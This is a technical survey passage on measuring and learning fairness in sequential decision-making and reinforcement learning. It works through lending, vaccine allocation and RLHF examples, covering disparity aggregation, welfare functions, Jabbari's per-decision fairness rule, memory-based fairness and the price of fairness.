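The simplest approach is to measure the disparity at each step. If *r* is the rate at which a group gets favourable decisions (its approval rate or true positive rate, for instance), the disparity at step *t* is

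$$\delta_t = r_{A,t} - r_{B,t}$$

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines short-term fairness in roughly this way, as equal outcomes or equal model performance across the people who take part in a given period. Ten years of lending yield ten disparities, which a researcher can combine in several ways:

$$\sum_t \delta_t \qquad \sum_t \delta_t^2 \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |\delta_t|$$

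With the plain sum, a 20-point advantage for A one year and a 20-point advantage for B the next add up to zero. That may be reasonable if the same people apply both times, but the people who lost out in the first year may never apply again. Squaring each year's gap, or taking its absolute value, before summing prevents this cancelling.

All three formulas give each year the same weight, however many people applied. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this weighting hides a large disparity. In the first round, a bank gets one application from group A and 100 from group B, and rejects them all. In the next round, it gets 100 from A and one from B, and approves them all. The two groups have equal approval rates within each round, so all three formulas give zero. But over both rounds, A gets 100 loans from 101 applications,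 while B gets one loan from 101.

Now suppose the bank gives B's only loan to someone in the first round instead. B still has one loan from 101 applications, but the disparities are now −1 and +100 percentage points, so the plain sum rises from 0 to 0.99 and the sum of squares from 0 to about 1. A bank minimising either sum would strongly prefer to approve B's second-round applicant, because each first-round applicant in B makes up only 1/100 of that year's rate, while the second-round applicant makes up all of it. Xu and colleagues call this *temporal discrimination*.

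### The long-term benefit rate

Their alternative is to add up first and divide afterwards. For each group *g*, they define a *supply* S, such as the number of would-be repayers who get loans, and a *demand* D, such as the number of would-be repayers who apply. The group's *long-term benefit rate* is

$$\frac{\eta_g^S}{\eta_g^D} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t S_{g,t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t D_{g,t}\right]}$$

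and the bias of a policy is the difference between the highest and the lowest rate of any group. With a single time step, this is just the one-shot measure. Other choices of supply and demand extend it beyond lending, for instance to vaccinations per new infection or to the share of incidents that inspectors discover.

Without discounting (γ = 1), both versions of the bank above have a bias of 99/101, or about 98 percentage points. With γ below 1, a loan in the second round counts for slightly less than one in the first. With more than two groups, the bias depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so rates of 40, 60 and 80 percent produce the same bias as 40, 41 and 80 percent.

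D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that adding up the decisions before calculating rates also changes the result in a long lending simulation. The simulated bank equalised true positive rates at every step, but the rates over the whole simulation were unequal. Srinivasan, who worked on the study, describes this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total.

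The two-year example shows how this happens. A group's overall rate is an average of its yearly rates, weighted by how many of its would-be repayers applied each year. For A this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and for B it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If *w* is the share of a group's would-be repayers who applied in year *t*, and both groups have the same rate *r* each year, the overall gap is

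$$\sum_t (w_{A,t} - w_{B,t})\, r_t$$

The gap is zero if the bank is equally generous every year, or if both groups' good applicants arrive at the same times.

The bank in this example was not clearly unfair. In each year, applicants who would have repaid had the same chance of a loan in either group, and A's good applicants may by chance have applied in a year when the bank was stricter. But if the bank relaxed its rules because most of the good applicants now came from B, the yearly rates would hide a serious problem. The total shows the gap, but an auditor still has to find out why the bank relaxed its rules.

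Closing the gap in year 2 would also require the bank to treat that year's applicants very unequally. After year 1, the bank has approved 40 of A's 80 would-be repayers. Even if it approves all 20 of A's would-be repayers in year 2, A's overall rate only reaches 60 percent. To bring B down to the same rate, the bank would have to approve 50 of B's 80 would-be repayers in year 2, or 62.5 percent, while approving 100 percent of A's.

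Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the size of the demand. If one group gets 10 vaccinations for 100 infections and another gets 1 for 10, the rates are equal, but the first group has ten times as many sick people. In lending, a policy could leave a group with very few qualified members and still achieve a perfect rate by approving all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest adding terms to the objective that stop demand from becoming too large (for infections) or too small (for qualified applicants).

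Demand can also shrink because people give up. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* reports a simulation in which applicants stop applying after repeated unjust denials, or after seeing how their peers fare. Without a fairness constraint, fairness appeared to improve, but only because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out. Any rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of people it is based on.

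### Equal returns

Another approach is to compare what each group gets from the process overall. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, treat each group as having its own MDP, with the same states and actions but possibly different starting points, rewards and transition probabilities. Their criterion, *return parity*, requires the groups' expected returns to differ by at most a small amount ε:

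$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; A\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; B\Big]\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

The meaning of return parity depends on the reward. In a recommender system, the reward could be users' satisfaction. In the lending model described earlier, it is the lender's profit, so return parity means only that the lender earns as much from one group as from the other, which is of little use to borrowers. Gohar and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues that avoids this problem by giving applicants a separate reward function and comparing groups on that.

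Return parity is sometimes impossible. Suppose A's members start in a state that gives a reward of 10 a year, B's members start in one that gives nothing, and no decision can move anyone between the two states. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 100 for A and 0 for B under every policy. Chi and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the unavoidable gap can be arbitrarily large.

They also proved an upper limit on the gap, which depends on how much the groups differ in their rewards, in the policies applied to them, and in how often they visit each state. A designer can change the last two but not the first. If both groups have the same rewards and face the same policy, the gap will be small as long as they spend similar amounts of time in each state. In lending, for example, neither group would spend much more time than the other with a poor credit score.

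### Where people end up, and how far they have come

Researchers who care about lasting effects often compare the groups at the end of the process. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared the qualification rates at which the two groups eventually settled. *Striking a Balance* is stricter and requires the groups' whole distributions of features to be equal at a late stage. Two groups with a mean credit score of 650 would fail this test if everyone in one group scored 650 while the other was split evenly between 500 and 800. Gohar and colleagues describe another variant, *tier balancing*, which requires people's underlying qualifications, rather than their observed scores, to be statistically independent of group membership after a given number of steps.

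Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare how much people's qualifications change instead. If *g*(*x*, *x*′) is the gain from moving from state *x* to state *x*′, *qualification gain parity* requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, x_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; A\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, x_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; B\Big]$$

The definition requires gains to be additive, so the gain over two steps is the sum of the gains over each. The total then depends only on where a person starts and finishes. If the gain is the change in credit score, a policy that takes group A from 600 to 650 and group B from 700 to 750 satisfies the definition, but the 100-point gap remains. To end with equal scores, group A would have to gain 100 points more than group B. Equal gains therefore cannot lead to equal final scores unless the groups start out equal.

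The choice between equal gains and equal final scores depends on what the lender is responsible for. Equal gains suit the view that a bank should not worsen existing inequality, while equal final scores suit the view that it should help remove it. Neither guarantees that anyone benefits. In the earlier worked example, the bank could equalise gains just by cutting lending to B, leaving B worse off than under profit maximisation.

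An evaluator who can't wait years for results could instead estimate how hard it would be for rejected people to qualify. Gohar and colleagues review several measures of this kind. One of them, *equal improvability*, requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants could get approved with a limited amount of effort. If raising their credit score by 20 points would get 30 percent of the rejected applicants in B approved but only 10 percent of those in A, the bank fails the test. Gohar and colleagues point out that such measures cover only one step ahead and leave out the effort people have already made.

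### Combining returns into one score

The gap between two groups is zero whether both get a return of 5 or both get 1, even though both are better off with 5. A *welfare function* accounts for this difference by combining the returns of several people or groups into a single score, which generally increases when someone's return increases.

The *generalised Gini* function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

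$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$$

Here *v*↑ is the sorted list, so *w*₁ is the weight of whoever is worst off. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a welfare function based on three properties: efficiency, impartiality and equity. As Reuel and Ma explain them, efficiency means choosing an outcome everyone prefers over one nobody prefers. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter which person gets which return. Equity follows the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, under which moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same.

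The *α-fair* family adds up a transformed version of each return *x*:

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ for } \alpha \ne 1, \qquad U(x) = \log x \ \text{ for } \alpha = 1$$

With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum. With α = 1 it ranks outcomes the same way as the product of the returns, known as *Nash welfare*, which researchers often express as the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, the best policy is the one that gives the worst-off person the highest return, which is called *max-min* fairness.

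The *coefficient of variation* measures only inequality. It is the standard deviation *s* of the returns divided by their mean *m*:

$$cv = \frac{s}{m}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(x_1-m)^2 + \dots + (x_n-m)^2}{n-1}$$

A lower value means a more equal outcome. Suppose one policy gives groups A and B returns of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each.

| Measure | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
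| Sum | 12 | 10 | (10, 2) |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.2 | 5 | (10, 2) |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 4.5 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Max-min | 2 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.94 | 0 | (5, 5) |

The Pigou-Dalton principle cannot settle the choice between (10, 2) and (5, 5). It ranks (6, 6) above (10, 2), but (5, 5) has a lower total, so the choice depends on how much total return one would give up for equality. The generalised Gini function ranks (5, 5) higher if the weight on the worse-off group is above 0.625, and the α-fair family does so if α is above about 0.65. A designer who sets the weight or α is making an ethical judgement, even if it looks like a technical one.

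The coefficient of variation also ranks (1, 1) above (10, 2), although both groups are worse off, so it should be reported alongside a measure of total return. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported total return alongside Jain's index, a measure of equality that is 1 when all returns are equal. They tested a simulated agent in a grid of four rooms with three goals, each of which counted towards a separate objective. A policy that maximised the sum of returns headed for the nearest goal and scored 0.086 on total return and 0.50 on Jain's index. A policy that maximised Nash welfare scored 0.082 and 0.996. The second policy achieved almost perfect equality with about 5 percent less total return, though the loss could be much larger where one group is harder to help.

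Most of these functions also require returns to be on a common scale. If we measured B's returns in units a tenth as large, the two outcomes would become (10, 20) and (5, 50). The second outcome would now have the higher sum and the first the higher minimum, reversing both rankings. Nash welfare would still rank the second outcome higher, since the products are 200 and 250. This dependence on scale matters little for loans in dollars but a great deal for something like user satisfaction.

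Nash welfare, the product of everyone's returns, is zero whenever anyone's return is zero, so (100, 0) and (1, 0) get the same value.

When the entries are groups, an unweighted welfare function also gives a group of 100 people as much influence as one of 10,000. Reuel and Ma describe a recommender system that uses a weighted form of Nash welfare, with a separate weight on each group's logarithm.

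### Fair on average or fair every time

Reinforcement learning usually involves chance, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories. A policy can be fair on average across them without being fair in any of them.

Suppose a bank flips a coin in its first year to choose between two groups, and from then on lends only to the chosen group. The groups' returns are either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and their expected returns are (5, 5). Another policy serves both groups at some extra cost and always produces (4, 4). We can score these policies with a welfare function W in two ways. We can apply W to the expected returns, written W(𝔼[G]), where G is the list of the groups' returns. Or we can apply W to the returns from each trajectory and then average the scores, written 𝔼[W(G)].

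| Score | Coin flip | Always (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, either way | 10 | 8 |
| Nash welfare of the expected returns | 5 | 4 |
| Expected Nash welfare | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum of the expected returns | 5 | 4 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 4 |

The order makes no difference for the sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It does for a non-linear function such as Nash welfare, which loses more from a return of 0 than it gains from a return of 10. More generally, *Jensen's inequality* implies that for any concave welfare function, meaning one with diminishing returns,

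$$\mathbb{E}[W(G)] \le W(\mathbb{E}[G])$$

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example to argue for averaging the scores, because otherwise a policy could count as fair even though it is unfair in every episode. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for Nash welfare under their version, while the version based on expected returns can be solved efficiently. Under their version, a policy may also have to depend on who has done well so far, which an ordinary MDP policy does not.

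Expected returns can still be a reasonable measure of fairness. If there is only one item and it can't be shared, a coin flip may be the fairest option, and a measure that rates it no better than always favouring A seems to overlook the equal chance it gives both people. It also matters whether the process repeats. If the same two people go through 100 short episodes with a new coin flip each time, their totals will probably be close to equal. But a bank's first ten years of lending happen only once, so the group that lost the coin flip would not benefit from the trajectories in which it won.

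Return parity, qualification gain parity and the long-term benefit rate all use expected values, so the coin-flipping bank could satisfy all three if the groups were otherwise alike. Researchers can detect the problem by running many simulations and averaging the absolute gap instead of the signed gap. For this bank, the average signed gap in returns is 0 and the average absolute gap is 10.

### Max-min training of language models

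Some researchers have applied max-min fairness to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model tends to favour the majority when groups disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore fitted a reward model for each group and maximised the expected reward of the worst-off one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this works poorly when the worst-off group is small. In their experiment, a minority had to make up about 20 percent of the population before it came close to parity, so they let the reward models share what the groups have in common. Other methods do not focus on one group. *APPA* (2026) gives every group an adaptive weight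 at each update, while Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each reward with past rewards for the same preference group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, proved a welfare guarantee that holds for all groups at once, even if they overlap. In a test of their method on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group could on average have done 8 percent better with the single mix of options that suited it best. Under a method that ignored groups, the figure was 28 percent. This research is about dividing benefits between groups and has little to do with long-term fairness, because the reward is for one response to one prompt, and the response does not change who asks next or what they need. That makes the problem closer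 to a contextual bandit than to ten years of lending.

### Choosing a definition

Researchers use many incompatible definitions of fairness and often don't justify their choice. Reuel and Ma give two reasons. Most papers deal with a single application, so their definitions fit that application and little else. Many definitions, such as α-fairness from computer networking and the Gini function from welfare economics, also come from other fields, which never agreed on one definition either. Reuel and Ma doubt that any definition will suit every case. Some definitions, such as equal gains and equal final scores, conflict arithmetically, so a better algorithm won't remove the conflict.

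Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tried to narrow the choice by starting from general principles. They proposed four axioms for any function that scores policies by the groups' expected returns:

- **Pareto optimality:** if a policy is better for some group and worse for none, it must get a higher score.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the names of the groups must not change the score.
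- **Continuity:** if one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two must score the same as it does.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio between each group's returns under them.

They proved that if every state has at least four available actions, only Nash welfare and functions that always rank policies the same way as it does satisfy all four axioms. Max-min violates Pareto optimality because it treats (2, 10) and (2, 5) as equally good. Both max-min and generalised Gini violate the axiom about ratios.

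That axiom has the most influence on the result, and it is open to dispute. It implies that halving A's return from 10 to 5 is offset by doubling B's from 2 to 4, since the product stays at 20. Someone who prioritizes the worst-off group would call this change an improvement, and someone who cares about the total would call it a loss. Anonymity is also disputable, because it rules out giving a group extra weight to make up for past exclusion. And since the axioms concern expected returns, a function that satisfies them can still rate the coin-flipping bank as fair.

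Nash welfare offers the worst-off only limited protection. Mandal and Gan proved that, with *n* groups, the best policy under Nash welfare gives each group at least 1/*n* of what it would get under the best max-min policy, and that no better guarantee is possible. A group could therefore lose up to half of that amount when there are two groups, and up to nine tenths when there are ten. Mandal and Gan also mention research on maternal and child healthcare that found max-min to offer better fairness guarantees. Reuel and Ma call the axioms a step forward but say that more work is needed on how to match a measure to a problem.

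*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) takes a more practical approach, letting people choose after training between policies that balance performance and fairness differently. Its premise is that people find it hard to say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. A bank might find it easier to choose between two lending policies with known profits and approval rates than to pick a value of α. But someone still has to decide which fairness measures to calculate for each policy, and if those are only yearly true positive rates, the bank in the two-year example will look perfectly fair.

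## Must a system be fair at every moment, or only in the end?

A bank that lends only to group A for five years and only to group B for the next five may give both groups the same number of loans overall. An auditor who looks only at the ten-year totals will find nothing wrong, but one who looks in year 3 will find that B has had no loans. Jabbari and colleagues took the strictest position on when to check, applying their rule to every decision, including those a system makes while it is still learning.

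### A rule for every decision

Let Q\*(*s*, *a*) be the action value of *a* in state *s* if the decision-maker acts as well as possible afterwards, and let L(*s*, *a*, *h*) be the probability that a learning algorithm chooses *a* after history *h*. The algorithm is *fair* if

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; L(s,a,h) \ge L(s,a',h)$$

for every state, every pair of actions and every round, in any MDP it might face. The definition allows a small probability δ of failure, since unlucky data can mislead any learner. In hiring, it means that a firm can't favour one group of applicants over another unless it is confident that the favoured group is worth more to it in the long run. If the two are worth the same, the firm must choose them with equal probability.

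"Worth" here means worth to the firm, so the discount factor γ affects what counts as fair. In the earlier example of a bank choosing between familiar applicants and a wider pool, the bank could lend to the familiar applicants forever and satisfy the rule if γ = 0.5.

Jabbari and colleagues saw no safe way to exempt even a small share of decisions from a fairness requirement. If a system may be unfair 1 percent of the time, all of that unfairness could fall on a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants. They instead proposed two ways to tolerate small violations in every decision. *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the algorithm choose a worse action with a probability at most α higher than that of a better one. *Approximate-action fairness* lets the algorithm favor a worse action only if its value is within α of the better one's.

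Suppose the wider pool is worth 1,140 to the bank and the familiar applicants 1,000. The bank can choose the familiar applicants at most 55 percent of the time under approximate-choice fairness with α = 0.1, but every time under approximate-action fairness with α = 200.

### Why a fair learner may need a million steps

Jabbari and colleagues proved that their exact rule can make learning extremely slow. Their example is a chain of states with two actions, one that moves a step to the right and one that returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

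If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, both actions are equally good in every state, and a fair algorithm must choose them with equal probability. If it gives 1, moving right is better in every state. The algorithm has no data to distinguish these cases until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose each action with equal probability at every step.

With 20 states, an explorer that chooses its moves by coin toss needs 19 moves to the right in a row to reach the last state, which takes an average of 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 tosses. An explorer that always moves right reaches it in 19 moves.

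More generally, with *n* states and *k* actions, only one of which moves forward, a fair algorithm needs on the order of *k*ⁿ steps to come close to the best policy. For ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, the number of steps grows only polynomially with *n*. Approximate-choice fairness hardly helps, because it reduces the bound only to about (*k*/(1 + *kα*))ⁿ. In the 20-state chain with α = 0.1, the learner may move right 55 percent of the time, but the expected wait is still about 190,000 steps.

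Some optimal policy always satisfies the exact fairness rule, so fairness hurts performance only while the algorithm is learning, as it did with bandits. The chain shows that no algorithm can be both fair and fast in every environment. But it is a worst case, in which one wrong move wipes out all progress, and a wrong move in lending may set the algorithm back much less.

Approximate-action fairness avoids the exponential dependence on the number of states. Because of discounting, a reward far in the future barely changes the value of an action today, so the learner can ignore it without breaking the rule. Jabbari and colleagues proved that the learning time must still grow exponentially with how far ahead the learner looks, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. They also designed an algorithm, Fair-E³, whose learning time is polynomial in everything else.

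Fair-E³ chooses actions at random in any state for which it lacks good estimates, which is always fair. Once it has good estimates for a state, it removes actions with estimated values too far below the best. The remaining actions differ in value by at most α, so it can choose freely among them, either to collect reward or to reach unfamiliar states. Many faster algorithms treat unfamiliar actions as good until the data show otherwise, which often violates fairness.

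The guarantee is more theoretical than practical. The bound on learning time grows with the fifth power of the number of states and contains the factor *k* to the power 1/(1 − γ), where *k* is the number of actions. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 when γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a lender that cares about the distant future, as long-term fairness seems to require.

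The rule also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination", because it forbids an algorithm from favouring a worse option but doesn't require it to favour a better one. For example, a firm could always hire from group A when A has the better candidate and toss a coin when group B does. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75 percent of the jobs. Jabbari and colleagues accept this and describe their definition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

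### Whose turn is it?

The exact rule also forbids taking turns. If lending to either of two people is equally valuable, the bank has to toss a coin every time, regardless of who received earlier loans. After 100 loans, one person will on average have received about eight more than the other. If they took turns, the difference would never exceed one. Jabbari and colleagues left open whether a guarantee could cover decisions at different times without a large loss of performance.

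To give people turns, a system has to track whose turn it is, and the current state may not show this. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a shop giving out doughnuts. The state records who is at the counter, but not how many doughnuts each person has already eaten. A list of this year's loan applicants likewise does not show who the bank turned down last year. Fairness is then *non-Markovian*, meaning it depends on the history and not just on the current state.

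Alamdari and colleagues measure fairness in two steps. They first calculate how well each person or group is doing at some point in the history, for instance how many doses of vaccine a country has received. They then combine these figures into a fairness score. Their definitions differ in when this happens:

- *Long-term fairness* uses only the end of the process.
- *Periodic fairness* uses regular intervals, such as every month.
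- *Anytime fairness* uses every step.
- *Bounded fairness* uses moments that meet some condition, such as the delivery of each further million doses.

Suppose countries A and B share 80,000 vaccine doses, which arrive in four monthly batches of 20,000. The table compares four schedules. The first and last come from Alamdari and colleagues. Each gap is the difference between the total doses each country has received so far.

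| Who gets each batch | Gap at the end | Average gap, checked every two months | Average gap, checked monthly | Sum of A's monthly leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| A, B, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Half each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four schedules satisfy long-term fairness, although the first gives country B nothing for two months of a pandemic. Checking every two months exposes that schedule but not the next two, so a planner who knows the dates of the checks can arrange to look fair on those dates. Even monthly checks, if they record only the size of the gap, can't distinguish the second schedule, in which A is never behind, from the third, in which each country is ahead for one month. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a measure that distinguishes them. It adds up how far each party is above or below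 the average at every step, so being ahead at one time can make up for being behind at another.

COVAX, the programme that distributed Covid-19 vaccines internationally, used history in this way. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

### Adding memory to the state

A designer can often restore the Markov property by making memory part of the state. The state becomes a pair (*s*, *m*), where *m* is a summary of the relevant history that a fixed rule updates after each step. For two people taking turns, *m* only needs to record who is next. For monthly checks, it also needs a counter for the time until the next check. If the overall score is the sum of the scores at each check, the designer can use those scores as rewards and apply standard reinforcement learning.

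Alamdari and colleagues proved exactly when a finite memory is enough. The measure of how well people are doing must have a finite number of possible values, and a machine with a finite number of internal states must be able to recognise the histories that lead to each value. Keeping track of who is next meets both conditions, but keeping a running total that can grow for ever does not.

Any real process ends, so the totals have a limit, but the number of possible combinations can still be enormous. With five customers and 100 doughnuts, some of which may go to waste, there are about 97 million possible sets of totals. A learner that treated each set as a separate situation would almost never see the same one twice.

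Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, *FairQCM* (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories), learns more from each real experience by generating others from it. Suppose the server gives a doughnut to customer 3, who has had two so far. Who comes to the counter next does not depend on the earlier totals, so the algorithm can calculate what would have happened if customer 3 had already had three doughnuts, or four, and learn from those cases as well as the real one. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the version that stores action values in a table converges to the optimal values under standard conditions.

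A neural-network version of FairQCM was tested in a simulated doughnut shop with five customers. Each customer was at the counter with probability 0.8 at each step, and a doughnut was wasted if the server chose someone who was absent. FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than versions of the same learner that had an explicit memory but no invented experiences. It also did better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, although the recurrent network learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

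In a lending simulation, the bank had to earn a 10 percent profit margin while keeping the number of loans to each group as equal as possible. All the methods met the profit target, and FairQCM kept the loan counts closest to equal. But the bank had only four possible borrowers, two in each group, and made 40 decisions. In both simulations, FairQCM also learned from larger batches of stored experiences, for example 2,048 at a time in the doughnut shop, compared with 64 for the versions with the same kind of memory. The results therefore show that it needs less real experience, but not that it needs less computation.

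### Forgetting on purpose

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, limit the size of the memory by letting it fade. If *u* is what a person receives at step *t*, the memory of what they have received so far is

$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t$$

where γₚ is a *past-discount factor* between 0 and 1. It works like the ordinary discount factor but in the other direction, giving less weight to benefits the further back they lie. With γₚ = 1 the system remembers everything, and with γₚ = 0 it sees only the current step. For any value below 1, the memory can never exceed *u*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γₚ), where *u*ₘₐₓ is the most that anyone can receive in one step, however long the process runs.

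In Kumar and Yeoh's example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps before Bob joins. Suppose Alice receives one item at each of those steps, and from then on the system gives each item to whoever has the lower remembered total. The past-discount factor determines how long Alice waits for her next item after Bob joins.

| γₚ | Steps until a past benefit counts half | Largest possible memory | Items Bob gets in a row |
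|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | no limit | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives. After five more steps, her total has fallen to 3.8 and Bob's has risen to 4.1, so Alice gets the next item.

Kumar and Yeoh argue that perfect recall would be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob during those ten steps. But the numbers would be the same if Bob had been there from the start and the system had refused him ten times. The formula records what people received, not whether they asked for it, so it gives past inequality less weight whether Bob was absent or excluded. A measure that also counts requests, such as the long-term benefit rate described earlier, can distinguish the two cases.

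Kumar and Yeoh also cite psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events and more readily forgive old wrongs. This research doesn't show that people are right to judge this way, especially when those who forget a wrong are the ones who benefited from it. Kumar and Yeoh themselves say that a full memory is especially relevant in areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

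The computational argument is stronger. Suppose a learner rounds each of ten people's totals to the nearest whole unit, and nobody can receive more than one unit per step. After 10,000 steps, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of totals with perfect recall, compared with about 10¹⁰ with γₚ = 0.9. Using averages instead of totals keeps the numbers small, but the system must then store the number of steps, and later decisions change the average less.

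In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, ten agents competed for two items at each step. Two agents consistently benefited more from the items, so a system that optimized only for efficiency would always give them the items. Kumar and Yeoh trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. They then measured inequality in the total each agent had received, without discounting.

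With perfect recall, the system learned to share fairly when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a system with no memory. The systems with fading memories could learn to share fairly at every length, and in long episodes they produced more equal totals than the system with perfect recall. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, while maximising the worst-off agent's total required 0.99.

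However, this happened under a fixed training budget, and a million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that perfect recall might work with enough training, though the amount needed grows with episode length. They did not test a memory that stores only how far each agent is ahead of the worst-off one, which Alamdari and colleagues used in their lending simulation. The numbers in such a memory would stay small as long as the system was sharing fairly, and no information about who is behind would be lost.

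### What fairness costs now and later

Fairness in every round may cost a decision-maker far more than fairness in the long run. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compare the two using a version of Liu and colleagues' lending model. They define the *price of fairness* as the largest share of its profit that a bank could lose by having to be fair:

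$$\mathrm{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{best profit under the fairness rule}}{\text{best profit without it}}\right)$$

where *I* ranges over all the situations the model allows. A price of 0 means that fairness is free, and a price close to 1 means that it can cost nearly everything. The fairness rule is that the two groups' mean credit scores must differ by at most *d* points after the loans have taken effect. A is now the group with the higher mean.

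For a single round, Jabbari and Wang proved that the price is at least 1 minus a constant times *d*, so it approaches 1 as the rule becomes stricter. Suppose the groups are the same size and have almost the same scores. Everyone in A is certain to repay, and each loan raises the borrower's score by one point. The bank only breaks even on loans to B, and those loans hardly change the borrowers' expected scores. All the bank's profit comes from A, but every loan to A widens the gap between the groups. If the gap may not exceed 0.1 points, the bank can lend to only about 10 percent of A and loses about 90 percent of its profit.

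Nobody gains from this, because the bank turns away people in A who would have repaid and B is no better off. The example also works only if the chance of repaying jumps from about one half to certainty between two almost identical scores, which would not happen with a realistic credit score.

Jabbari and Wang found that the price of fairness can be high even when the two groups' score distributions are nearly the same, as long as the bank never makes loans that are bad for both itself and the borrower. In their example, the groups differ only in a small share of their members. If that share is 1 percent and a loan adds one point to a borrower's score, the loans can shift a group's mean by only 0.01 points, so the price is high only if *d* is smaller than that.

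Over many rounds, the bank can raise the weaker group's scores instead of holding the stronger group back. Jabbari and Wang consider an *investment policy*, which lends to everyone whose score a loan is likely to raise, even if the bank expects to lose money on some of these loans at first. In the earlier worked example, this policy would lend to people with a 0.9 or 0.7 chance of repaying but not to those with a 0.4 chance. The borrowers' scores tend to rise until they reach the maximum, and the bank then earns as much as it can from them.

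Suppose a bank loses 0.5 a year lending to a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying. After three years of loans, that chance rises to 0.9 and the bank earns 0.5 a year. The bank recovers its losses by the end of the sixth year, and over a century the initial loss is trivial. The proofs rely on the same reasoning. Jabbari and Wang add up profits without discounting over an unlimited number of rounds, so any finite initial loss eventually becomes a negligible share of the total. A bank that discounts future profits would profit from this borrower only if its discount factor γ were above about 0.79.

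Jabbari and Wang give two versions of the long-run result, each holding with at least 99 percent probability. In the first, the bank updates people's scores after every loan and stops lending to anyone who defaults. The gap between the groups shrinks, and the price falls to a level proportional to the chance of default. In the second, the bank gives each person many loans before each update, and the price falls to zero.

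Both versions need strong assumptions. When scores change after every loan, the chance of default must be at most β/(*N x*ₘₐₓ) for everyone the bank might invest in, where β is A's initial advantage, *x*ₘₐₓ is the highest score and *N* is a large constant. With an advantage of 10 points on a 100-point scale and *N* as low as 10, the limit is 1 percent. The bank loses money on people with a 1 percent chance of default only if a default costs it more than 99 times what a repayment earns. Most lenders would already profit from lending to such people, so they would have nobody left to invest in.

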